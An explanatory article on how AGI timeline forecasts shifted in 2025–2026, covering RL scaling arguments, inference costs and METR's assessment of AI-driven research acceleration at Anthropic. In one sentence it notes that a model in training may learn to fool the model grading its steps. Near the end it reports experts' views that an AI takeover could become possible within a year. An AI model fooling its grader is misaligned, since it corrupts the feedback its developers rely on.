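Lifland's AGI median moved further because he also expected a longer gap between automated coding and AGI. In April 2025 he had put AGI one year after a superhuman coder, and by January 2026 he put it about three years after the Automated Coder. The model alone gave a gap of around six years. Lifland shortened it because the model leaves out the effects of AI on chip development and on the wider economy. He moved the model's date for the Automated Coder a year and a half later and its date for AGI a year and a half earlier.

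### An old mode and a new median

In January 2026 the Guardian, the Independent and other newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his forecast. The Guardian article, as the Irish Examiner reprinted it, put autonomous coding in "the early 2030s, as opposed to 2027", and superintelligence in 2034.

These articles were comparing the authors' old modal year with the new model's output at median settings. The settings were also Lifland's, which the project's website displayed by default, though the articles presented the results as Kokotajlo's. Comparing each person's medians gives a smaller delay:

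| Comparison | 2025 | January 2026 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers: most likely year for coding, then the new model's output | 2027 | Early 2030s | About four years or more |
| Kokotajlo's median for coding | Early 2028 | Late 2029 | Just under two years |
| Lifland's median for coding | 2030 | Early 2032 | About a year and a half |

The 2034 date for superintelligence comes from one run of the model with median settings, which can be misleading. Lifland's adjustments imply that the model's median date for AGI, which should come before superintelligence, was around mid-2036. The median is later than the single run's date because some simulated runs take decades.

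The reporting was careful in some respects. The Guardian article made clear that 2027 was a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines. It also quoted Kokotajlo saying that the authors' timelines "were longer than 2027 when we published". The AI Futures Project admitted that it had not displayed its old medians prominently, and it changed the website's default to Kokotajlo's settings. In the comments on a forum copy of its correction, the group said it had written to each publication. Only one replied, and it denied that its article contained any mistake.

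The headlines were right that Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, but they exaggerated the size of the change and made a revised estimate look like a firm prediction that had failed.

### Were reasoning models' limits the reason?

Wiblin's explanation in January 2026 centred on reasoning models. Besides pointing to their failure to generalise, he argued that companies couldn't repeat the previous year's gains. More than two-thirds of the models' improvement seemed to have come from longer thinking, which companies had scaled up from almost nothing. The world didn't have enough chips to give every user's question ten or a hundred times more thinking time. Citing calculations by the philosopher Toby Ord, Wiblin added that reinforcement learning was also proving expensive.

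Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of very early automation because he had expected a large gain from scaled-up reinforcement learning and did not see it. Kokotajlo's August revision followed Greenblatt's, so the same disappointment probably explains part of it.

This explanation fits Lifland less well. His recorded reasons are corrections to a forecasting model, the "downlift" finding and the results of a new model, and the project singled out its lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research. Wiblin also raised research speed, but as an old worry that had regained attention rather than as a limit of reasoning models. That worry would apply to any AI that helps researchers.

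Patel's main objection, that chatbots forget what users teach them, also applied to models before o1. He counted reasoning as a point in the models' favour. In June he urged sceptics to read how o3 worked through a problem, and wrote that it was "actually reasoning". He didn't make the cost and narrowness of reinforcement learning a large part of his case until December.

Some people drew a different conclusion from the same evidence. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's correction thought that the jaggedness of models trained with reinforcement learning had made some kinds of early AGI less likely, but that AI's results at the International Mathematical Olympiad had made others more likely. His median stayed around 2032 or 2033, and may even have moved a year earlier, partly because he expected AI companies to afford more computing power. Anthropic had told the American government in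 March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explained why he doubted this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*

Wiblin said he wasn't very confident in his explanation. He noted that on an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks, the best models improved about twice as fast after April 2024 as before, and GPT-5 fit the faster trend. He would have been shocked to see fully automated AI research in 2027, but found it plausible by 2029 or 2030. Companies had run into diminishing returns before, first with pretraining and then with training chatbots on human feedback, and each time they had found something else to scale. A forecaster who expected slower progress in 2026 had to believe that reinforcement learning was also reaching diminishing returns and that nothing was ready to replace it.

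## Does reinforcement learning scale too poorly to sustain short timelines?

Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher whose calculations Wiblin cited, made the most detailed case that reinforcement learning (RL) would soon need much more computation to keep producing gains. His essays from autumn 2025 contain two arguments. The first is about how much a model can learn from each unit of computation, and the second is about how much OpenAI's models improved as the company spent more on RL. People often confuse the two, which is easy to do because the numbers 10,000 and 1,000,000 appear in both with different meanings.

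### How little a model learns from each attempt

Ord set out the information argument in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025), comparing pretraining with RL by counting bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

In pretraining, the model is given the correct next token after every prediction. GPT-4's vocabulary had about 100,000 tokens, so an untrained model could learn up to about 16 bits from each one. After training on trillions of tokens, a model can already partly predict the next one, and Ord estimated that it learns about 3 bits per token for most of its training. As a rough check, he divided GPT-4's storage capacity, about 3 × 10¹³ bits, by the roughly 10¹³ tokens it trained on, which also gives 3 bits.

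In RL on checkable tasks, the model writes a whole attempt and then learns only whether it succeeded. DeepSeek's first R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem on the AIME, a hard American mathematics competition for school students. On METR's tasks, which take much longer, Ord guessed that o3 needed about a million tokens of output. His figures give these limits:

| Training | Tokens written per verdict | Most it can learn per token | Pretraining's advantage |
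|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 1 | 3 bits | |
| RL on hard mathematics | 10,000 | 0.0001 bits | 30,000 times |
| RL on long software tasks | 1,000,000 | 0.000001 bits | 3,000,000 times |

Ord says RL reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000. The problem gets worse as companies train models on longer tasks, which they must do to automate a programmer's job.

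Even one bit per attempt is a maximum. If the model succeeds with probability p, the verdict carries

information = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p) bits.

That is 1 bit when p is 50%, 0.47 when it is 90%, and 0.08 when it is 99%. Training a fairly reliable model to become very reliable therefore gives it even less to learn from.

Ord listed several reasons not to rely too heavily on this argument. It only sets an upper limit on what a model could learn, and the model may learn far less. Much internet text is nearly worthless, while knowing whether an attempt worked is almost always useful. Developers can also give partial credit. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) describes feedback quality as something developers can scale, just as they can scale compute. Grading only the final answer takes little compute but gives weak feedback. A second model can grade the intermediate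 steps, but this takes more compute, and the model in training may learn to fool the grader, as in Karpathy's example.

RL produced large gains in 2025 despite the lack of information. Ord's best guess was that RL teaches a few skills in depth, while pretraining teaches a little about everything. DeepMind's early Atari agents became superhuman at individual games, but training on one game usually made them worse at learning another. Ord expected reasoning models to show fewer of the unexpected abilities that people kept finding in GPT-3 and GPT-4.

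An experiment from October 2026 gives him some support. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 12B, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other subjects one got better while the other got worse. When the team added 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training, it improved at coding but not generally in other subjects.

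Narrow learning matters more for forecasts of TED-AI than for forecasts of the Automated Coder. A company can use RL to train models directly on programming, so the Automated Coder could still arrive early. TED-AI would also need skills for many jobs that nobody has built training tasks for.

### Reading OpenAI's charts

Ord made his other argument, which doesn't depend on information theory, in *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025). It uses two graphs that OpenAI released with o1. One shows o1's accuracy on the AIME rising as OpenAI trained it with more RL, and the other shows accuracy rising as o1 spent longer thinking about each problem.

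OpenAI had left the numbers off the horizontal axes, but Ord judged from the spacing that each axis covered a hundredfold increase. A later copy of the graphs with relative numbers, included in the November version of his essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, confirmed this. He then checked the RL result against a chart from the o3 launch, which covers a much larger increase on another version of the AIME.

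| What OpenAI increased | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1's thinking time | 100 times | 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| o1's RL | 100 times | 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| RL from early o1 to o3 | 10,000 times | 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

A tenfold increase in RL therefore buys about half as much as a tenfold increase in thinking time. If b is the gain from thinking ten times longer, the same improvement can come from either source:

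gain = b × log₁₀(inference factor) = (b ÷ 2) × log₁₀(RL factor).

Multiplying through by 2 and dividing by b gives Ord's rule:

RL factor = (inference factor)².

Matching the gain from a hundredfold increase in thinking time takes 10,000 times more RL training, and matching the gain from a threefold increase takes about ten times more. These figures follow a rule based on slightly rounded gains. With the exact gains in the table, matching the hundredfold increase takes about 4,300 to 7,400 times more RL.

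Ord found two other comparisons that fit the rule. o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to reach the same score, and OpenAI had trained it with about ten times as much RL. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks, which would fit another tenfold increase in RL. But Ord inferred that increase from the rule, so the GPT-5 comparison can't also test the rule. Newer models may also differ in ways unrelated to the amount of RL.

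Ord applies the rule to a thousandfold increase in thinking time because two earlier studies had found that it improves results about as much as a hundredfold increase in training compute, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. Under the rule, achieving the same improvement through RL would require 1,000 squared, or a million, times as much RL compute. A company whose training compute grows fourfold a year would need ten years to increase RL that much, compared with a little over three years for the hundredfold increase in pretraining.

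The answer depends heavily on the exponent. With an exponent of 1.5 instead of 2, the company would need 32,000 times more RL, which would take about seven and a half years.

### Why the cost stayed hidden

RL looked like a bargain because companies started from almost nothing. In January 2025 Amodei wrote that spending $1 million instead of $0.1 million was "enough to get huge gains". Ord illustrated the effect by supposing that RL took o1's total training compute to 1.01 times its pretraining compute, and o3's to 1.1 times. Further tenfold increases look very different:

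| RL compute (pretraining = 1) | Total training compute | Change from the last tenfold increase in RL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.09 times |
| 1 | 2 | 1.8 times |
| 10 | 11 | 5.5 times |
| 100 | 101 | 9.2 times |

By Ord's rule, each of these increases helps about as much as letting the model think three times as long. A company that serves millions of users would gladly pay 9% more for training to avoid tripling the cost of every answer, but it would be much less willing to pay 5.5 times more.

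Judging from a chart at the July 2025 launch of Grok 4, Ord thought xAI was already using as much compute for RL as for pretraining. He believed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were close behind. He estimated that companies had increased RL compute about a millionfold while at most doubling the total cost of training, and could not do so again. xAI had trained Grok 4 in a datacentre with 200,000 chips. Another millionfold increase would mean replacing each chip with five datacentres of that size and using five years of the world's electricity.

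In the October essay, he still allows for one more jump in reasoning ability from ten times more RL, and in the November version he allows for "another jump or two" from ten or a hundred times more.

### When the growth had to slow

In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI's Josh You had already examined how long the fast growth could last. The article started from OpenAI's statement that it had used ten times as much compute to train o3 as o1, which almost certainly referred to RL. OpenAI released the two models about four months apart. If companies kept making tenfold increases every few months, RL would soon reach the scale of their largest training runs, and could then grow only as fast as those runs, about fourfold a year.

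The timing depended on how much compute RL was already using, which OpenAI had not published. Other companies' figures varied enormously:

| Model | RL compute | Share of pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | About 6 × 10²³ FLOP | About 20% |
| Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About 10²³ FLOP | Less than 1% |
| Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning | Less than 10²⁰ FLOP | Less than 0.01% |

Nvidia and Microsoft had first trained their models on reasoning that other models wrote, so their figures may be a poor guide to the cost of advancing the frontier. The largest training runs of any kind used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly 170 times as much as R1's RL. A company that started from R1's level and increased its RL compute tenfold every four months would close that gap in about nine months. Josh You concluded that the growth could slow within a year or so.

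TechRepublic's *Innovations in AI Reasoning Models Will Slow Within 1 Year, Warns Analyst* (2025) made the forecast sound more certain than it was. The analyst, Josh You, wrote that progress "may" slow after compute growth did. He noted that progress could continue if better data and algorithms had produced most of the gains. But he also worried that developers might run out of suitable problems, or that experiments to find good training methods might cost far more than the final run.

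Josh You and Ord broadly agreed about when RL would stop being cheap to scale up, but differed in emphasis over how much models would improve before then. Josh You noted that accuracy had risen steadily with each tenfold increase in RL, much as it had in pretraining, and expected the next few increases to bring large gains. Ord measured the same kind of trend and found that each tenfold increase brought only a small gain.

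The slowdown matters for short timelines because a tenfold increase in RL compute would take about 20 months instead of four. Todd had expected companies to use up to 100 times more RL compute than for o1 within two years. By Ord's rule, a 100-fold increase would help only as much as letting the model think ten times longer. Further gains would have to come mainly from longer thinking, which the company pays for every time someone uses the model.

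That would also affect an intelligence explosion. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4 to speed up its research. If each copy needed 100 times more computation to think well enough, the same chips could run only 3,000 copies.

### The falling price of an answer

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) is the most direct reply. Epoch agreed with much of Ord's account, including that extra thinking often seems to improve results more cheaply than extra RL when a model can already solve a kind of problem, and that hard tasks need long outputs. But Epoch doubted that those outputs would stay expensive.

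In April 2025, o4-mini needed roughly 43 million output tokens to solve about 27% of FrontierMath, while GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or fivefold a year. Epoch roughly estimated that the cost of a fixed level of ability falls five to ten times a year across different cases. Developers lower this cost by training small models to imitate large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and running them on better chips.

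The best-known example is ARC-AGI-1. *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, put the price of o3's top score there at $4,500 per puzzle. Within a year, the price of matching that score had fallen 400-fold to $11. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* put the cost of paying a person at about $5 per puzzle, so the AI's price fell from 900 times a person's to about twice.

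The price fell much faster than Epoch's general estimate because the starting price was so high. OpenAI had also run o3 in a cheaper mode, which scored 75.7% at $27 per puzzle. The expensive mode used 172 times as much compute to gain another 12 points. From the $27 result, the price fell by a little more than half in a year while the score rose by about 15 points. That is good progress, but a forecaster who expects every expensive AI answer to become 400 times cheaper within a year would be wrong.

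Epoch's more modest rate still makes a large difference to timelines. If the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of five to ten each year, an answer that is 1,000 times too expensive becomes affordable in three to a little over four years. By Ord's rule, the same improvement through RL takes ten years. Epoch cautioned that the rate might not last, because very small models may never make good agents, and models that imitate larger ones tend to be brittle and look better on benchmarks than they are.

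Ord is also concerned about the newest abilities, which people pay for before prices fall. In Epoch's example, building a difficult piece of software costs $50,000 with the first AI that can do it, $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after that. If the same work takes an engineer a month, it costs about $17,000 at $100 an hour, so the AI would be cheaper within a year. High prices would delay automation by a year or two in such a case, but could delay it for longer where a company needs thousands of AI researchers at once.

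### How firm is the exchange rate?

Epoch also thought Ord had too little data to support a figure as precise as 10,000. He had estimated slopes from a few points on charts that OpenAI chose to publish, and outsiders don't know many of the details that affect such trends. OpenAI may not have tried hard to make RL efficient for o1 and o3, because RL was still a small part of the training cost.

Epoch illustrated how much the method matters with an experiment in which one RL recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, which DeepSeek popularized. A steeper slope helps much more than a one-off efficiency gain. If a company needs a millionfold increase in RL compute, or six tenfold steps, a method that uses compute ten times as efficiently removes one step. A method that doubles the slope removes three, so the company needs only 1,000 times more RL compute and, at fourfold growth a year, gets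 there in five years instead of ten.

That recipe comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Devvrit et al.), which tested it in a run of up to 100,000 GPU-hours and found that smaller runs predicted the result well. That run is very small by the standards of frontier companies, since xAI's 200,000 chips could do as many GPU-hours in half an hour. The result also doesn't show that OpenAI's slope has doubled since o3, because OpenAI may already have been using something better than GRPO.

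Later work supports Ord on the general shape of the curve. Meta reported in April 2026 that its Muse Spark model improved by about the same amount each time RL compute grew by a given factor. Meta showed this pattern on the training problems, where gains are easiest to get, but also reported smooth gains on held-out problems.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found the same shape in a setting where they could control everything. They trained small language models, with 5 million to 1 billion parameters, on human chess games and then used RL on chess puzzles. They tried 36 combinations of pretraining and RL. In the range they studied, the results fit

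accuracy = A + B × log₁₀(RL compute).

Models with more pretraining had both a higher A and a higher B, so each tenfold increase in RL helped them more. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics followed the same pattern. The value of RL therefore depends on the model a company starts with, which a fixed exchange rate like Ord's doesn't account for. If companies also keep scaling up pretraining, RL should give better returns than his charts imply.

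The chess results are less encouraging for anyone hoping to rely on RL alone. The best share of compute to spend on RL rose with the total budget, but it reached only 32% for the 20-million-parameter model. In Shen and colleagues' fitted curves, the best share was 20% to 28% for models of 50 million to 680 million parameters. If large models behave similarly, spending ten times as much on RL as on pretraining would be wasteful, much as Ord argued.

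Cheng and colleagues also fitted curves to RL training and found that the curves' accuracy in predicting later results varied with the training data and the subject. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, from October 2026, still describes the research on the question as sparse. Ord's square rule is a reasonable summary of OpenAI's 2024 and early 2025 models on competition mathematics, but it is a weak basis for a ten-year extrapolation.

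### Problems that more thinking cannot solve

Ord's rule compares two ways of improving at tasks the model can already sometimes do. But if a model has no chance of finishing a task, extra thinking time doesn't help, so no increase in inference can match the effect of training. Epoch argued that RL had made many of METR's tasks possible for the first time. Ord agreed that RL lets models use much longer chains of thought, about 30 times longer in the Claude models he examined, and thought this was its main benefit. Companies have to pay for the longer chains as well as the training.

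Some researchers doubt that RL adds new abilities and suspect that it mainly makes a model more likely to use reasoning it already had. One way to check is to give the original model many attempts at each problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. A model with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt has a 64% chance of solving a problem at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Cheng and colleagues ran this test. On mathematics, models trained with RL usually solved more problems than the original models in a single attempt, but fewer when given 1,024 attempts. On a planning task called BoxNet, which the original Qwen model rarely solved, RL raised the single-attempt score from 3.8% to 9.9% and the score over 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%.

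They also compared the methods the models used on 240 questions. After RL, Qwen used an average of 2.66 different methods per question, down from 3.24. Yet about 13% of its answers used a method that had not appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question. This doesn't prove that RL invented those methods. If the original model used a method 2% of the time, 16 attempts would miss it about 72% of the time.

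The chess models showed a similar mixture. On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves the model already favoured. On hard ones, it brought out some correct moves the model had almost never chosen, but it also strengthened wrong ones. The larger models' scores over 16 attempts barely changed.

These tests probably understate what RL does in practice. A company with a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts needs some way to recognise the success, which is hard outside mathematics and code. Repeated short attempts also can't replace one long piece of work in which the model notices a mistake and changes its plan. But the tests used small models and short training runs, so they can't show how far RL will extend the tasks that frontier models can finish.

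Short timelines depend on whether a few more large increases in RL can make models capable of months of programming work before RL growth slows to the pace of total compute. The fast growth of time horizons in early 2026 doesn't settle this, because Ord had also allowed for another jump or two. Ord and Epoch would expect clearly different results only after a company had been unable to increase RL faster than its total compute for a year or more. Outsiders would struggle to tell when this had happened, because the leading companies rarely publish how much compute they use for RL.

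## Why did dates move earlier again in 2026?

The AI Futures Project ended 2025 with a new model in which AI speeds up research only slightly until it can do all of a company's coding. Its forecasters moved their dates earlier in April, August and November 2026. Better coding agents drove the April revision. By far the largest change came in November, after METR had spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that AI was already speeding up the company's research a great deal.

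### April: a shorter doubling time

On 2 April Kokotajlo moved his median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both also moved their medians for TED-AI about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project attributed much of the change to METR's time horizons. In January METR had added longer tasks to its task suite and removed flawed ones, and horizons grew faster on the new version than on the old. Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 continued the fast trend that had begun in 2024.

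Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from five and a half months to four, and Lifland cut his to four and a half. For Kokotajlo, the shorter doubling time mattered more than the lower 80% horizon he now required for an Automated Coder, one working year instead of three. Suppose the best model has an 80% horizon of one hour and the doubling time stays constant:

| Doubling time | Horizon needed | Wait |
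|---|---|---|
| 5.5 months | 3 working years | 69 months |
| 4 months | 3 working years | 50 months |
| 4 months | 1 working year | 44 months |

The shorter doubling time removes 19 months and the lower requirement removes 6. Kokotajlo's median moved by only about 18 months, probably because the project's model already lets doublings speed up as AI improves, which leaves less time for these changes to remove.

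Some of this revision came from correcting older measurements. METR's new tasks showed that horizons had been growing faster since 2024 than people had thought, which would have shortened the forecast even if no company had released a new model. The new models also showed that the fast growth had lasted a few months longer, whereas in December Kokotajlo had leaned towards thinking it was temporary.

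The forecasters also considered evidence beyond METR's tasks. Claude Code reached annualised revenue of over $2.5 billion in early February, nine months after its release. They estimated that events were moving about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, which would bring the Automated Coder in 2028. Some company researchers they respected also kept predicting automated research even sooner than the project did. The forecasters gave this little weight because many other researchers disagreed, but they reasoned that if nobody inside the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it.

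### August: coding uplift and revenue

Time horizons soon became less useful. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. In the spring, METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. A better model would succeed on nearly every task in the suite, so METR could not tell how much better it was.

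The AI Futures Project was also unsure whether any finite horizon would be enough for an Automated Coder. In their August update, Lifland and colleagues therefore added two other ways to date the milestone, and gave most weight to coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes a company's software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assumed that the extra part, uplift minus 1, grows exponentially:

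wait = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) ÷ (present uplift − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of about 20 for an Automated Coder. Those estimates put the Automated Coder 21 months away, in May 2028. His overall median was earlier, November 2027, partly because uplift in the full model grows faster as AI takes over more of the work.

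The present uplift is hard to measure, and the answer depends heavily on it. METR had run a trial that found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low, because programmers who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's employees estimated their own uplift at about 4 in April. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, these are the resulting dates:

| Present uplift | Wait from August 2026 | Automated Coder |
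|---|---|---|
| 1.2 (top of METR's trial) | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 2 (Kokotajlo) | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 4 (Anthropic's staff) | 13 months | September 2027 |

Kokotajlo also based his doubling time partly on Anthropic's surveys, in which the uplift staff reported had risen from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Staff may exaggerate, but he argued that a constant exaggeration would not explain such fast growth. He still chose a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt.

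A survey from May suggests more caution about assuming exponential growth. METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had increased the value of their work. Respondents estimated that the tools multiplied it by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they forecast 2.5 for March 2027. The estimated gain more than tripled in a year, from 0.3 to 1, but respondents expected it to grow by only half over the next year. They may have been bad at imagining exponential growth. METR also doubted that the gains were as large as people reported.

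The other new method used revenue, which had grown about tenfold for every 15 points that AI gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a score that combines many benchmarks. The forecasters extended that relationship to the revenue they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. However, combined revenue can give a misleading impression of acceleration. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the frontier companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. As Anthropic's share of the total rises, the combined growth rate rises too, even if neither company speeds up.

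Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave him nearly the same date. That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because he chose the inputs for all three, and the group admitted it might have unconsciously picked values that confirmed its existing views. The August update brought dates forward by roughly half a year overall. The forecasters also specified that their dates now assumed companies would go as fast as technically possible, without government intervention or a voluntary pause. They had not settled this before, so the August dates are not strictly comparable with the earlier ones.

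### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that it had not reached that point. It invited METR to check, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

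Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

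METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

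The newest models in that calculation were not available to the public. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three unreleased models, which METR called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate Anthropic published with its Haiku 5.5 model, before METR added the newest data, was 1.7.

METR then looked for the cause of the acceleration. It was confident that training computation had not started growing faster. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration in late 2025, but METR thought these were unlikely to have sustained it for a year. It estimated that AI accounted for most of the acceleration in October 2026, "perhaps" about 80%, but stressed that this estimate was uncertain.

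The acceleration seems to have begun around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours, which fits with forecasts moving earlier in 2026. One Anthropic researcher described finding promising directions by giving Claude ten ideas and seeing which worked, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI). Researchers told METR that AI mostly assisted them and did not yet make major contributions on its own, although METR saw signs that this would change soon.

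Employees' own estimates were far higher. In informal polls, users of the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up a whole company by the same amount. If staff were 12 times as productive while models improved only twice as fast, something other than their working speed, such as computing power for experiments, must have been limiting progress.

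METR also looked for limits that might stop the acceleration in the next year, such as shortages of computing power, data or ideas for better algorithms. It found no evidence of any, but it was not confident because its view had changed several times as it got more information.

### What Anthropic removed

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic, which had the right to redact anything not already public, removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Outsiders can therefore inspect only the part of the argument that rests on the benchmark trend. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the acceleration would provide "a roadmap for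 others to go faster".

Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast. But METR chose its own conclusions, and some of them were embarrassing for Anthropic. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold. METR also found that the public version of Anthropic's August report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The company had written that progress had sped up by "less than a factor of 2", while METR got 1.97 using Anthropic's private data.

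By the start of December, 80,000 Hours had added that Anthropic had changed its position. In its latest filing for the share sale, the company said it had crossed its own threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models.

### From a speed-up to a date

Five days after METR's report, Lifland and colleagues published new forecasts. They first estimated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Roughly, they took 80% of the extra 0.9 in METR's benchmark figure, which is about 0.7, and added it to 1.

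Fewer than 4% of their model's simulated runs with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, had reached a 1.7-fold acceleration by November 2026. Speeding up overall AI progress 1.7-fold also takes much more than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity. If half of progress comes from better algorithms and half from growing computing power, as *AI 2027* assumed, AI must make algorithmic progress about 2.4 times faster to speed up the total by 1.7. Researchers' productivity would have to rise even more than that, because they also need computing power for experiments.

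They then used several methods to date the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):

| Method | Date for SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' self-reported productivity gains | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI can do at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
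| Keep only the model's runs that match a 1.7-fold acceleration in November 2026 | February 2027 |

To get the February date, the forecasters ran their old model many times with different settings, discarded the runs in which AI had not sped up research enough by November, and took the median date of the rest. The remaining runs mostly have AI with better research taste and include the further speed-up from automation. When the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold acceleration in May, the median moved later, because AI's influence had typically grown even faster in the runs selected using only the November figure.

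Filtering relies on a model that has just failed a test. If a forecaster gives an event less than a 4% chance and it then happens, the settings may have been an unlucky choice, but the model may also be wrong in a way that no settings can fix. The group looked for mistakes in the model but could not reach strong conclusions. The simpler methods avoid this problem, but three of them depend on data from Anthropic or its staff, so they agree on late 2027 partly because they use the same numbers.

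All the authors now thought SAR would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed the work down. They gave TED-AI between a 35% and a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Previously, Lifland's median for SAR had been about 2030, and Kokotajlo had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors published quickly because they considered the matter urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors but doubted that any would undermine the main conclusions.

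The forecasters also calculated that AI's speedup of progress was five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. That figure depends on how one converts the scenario's multipliers, which cover only algorithmic progress, to overall progress. With the even split between algorithms and computing power, a 1.7-fold acceleration falls between the scenario's figures for early 2026 and January 2027. That would put Anthropic roughly on schedule, so the forecasters must have used a different conversion. On either calculation, events had caught up with the scenario, though as recently as August its authors had put the pace of events at 70% to 90% of the scenario's.

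### Cotra, Christiano and Greenblatt

Several other researchers changed their minds or spoke up in the same weeks. After reading her METR colleagues' report on the investigation, Ajeya Cotra thought Anthropic's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" looked "already" crossed. Her statement, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concerns the present pace and gives no date for AGI.

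Ryan Greenblatt's change was larger. He had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. According to 80,000 Hours, he now said he had been seriously wrong and that the report had greatly raised his estimate of the chance of superintelligence within one or two years. Fifteen months earlier, he had given fully automated AI research, a lesser milestone, a 15% chance by the start of 2029. His colleague Buck Shlegeris gave AI companies about a one in three chance of building superintelligence within a year.

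The most alarming forecast came from Paul Christiano, a researcher known for his work on aligning AI with human intentions, in three days of talks in November and then a podcast with Patel. According to Mowshowitz, Christiano expected very rapid progress very soon, with a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause until companies had much better alignment and security.

These views are about different events. Christiano was describing how soon a takeover could become possible, and Greenblatt was describing a shift in his beliefs but did not give a new median in that statement. The views are also not independent, because the same report prompted much of the change and Greenblatt's estimates had already influenced Kokotajlo's. Their agreement is mainly evidence that people who know the field well found METR's judgement credible, including the part they could not read.

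### One jump or a faster trend?

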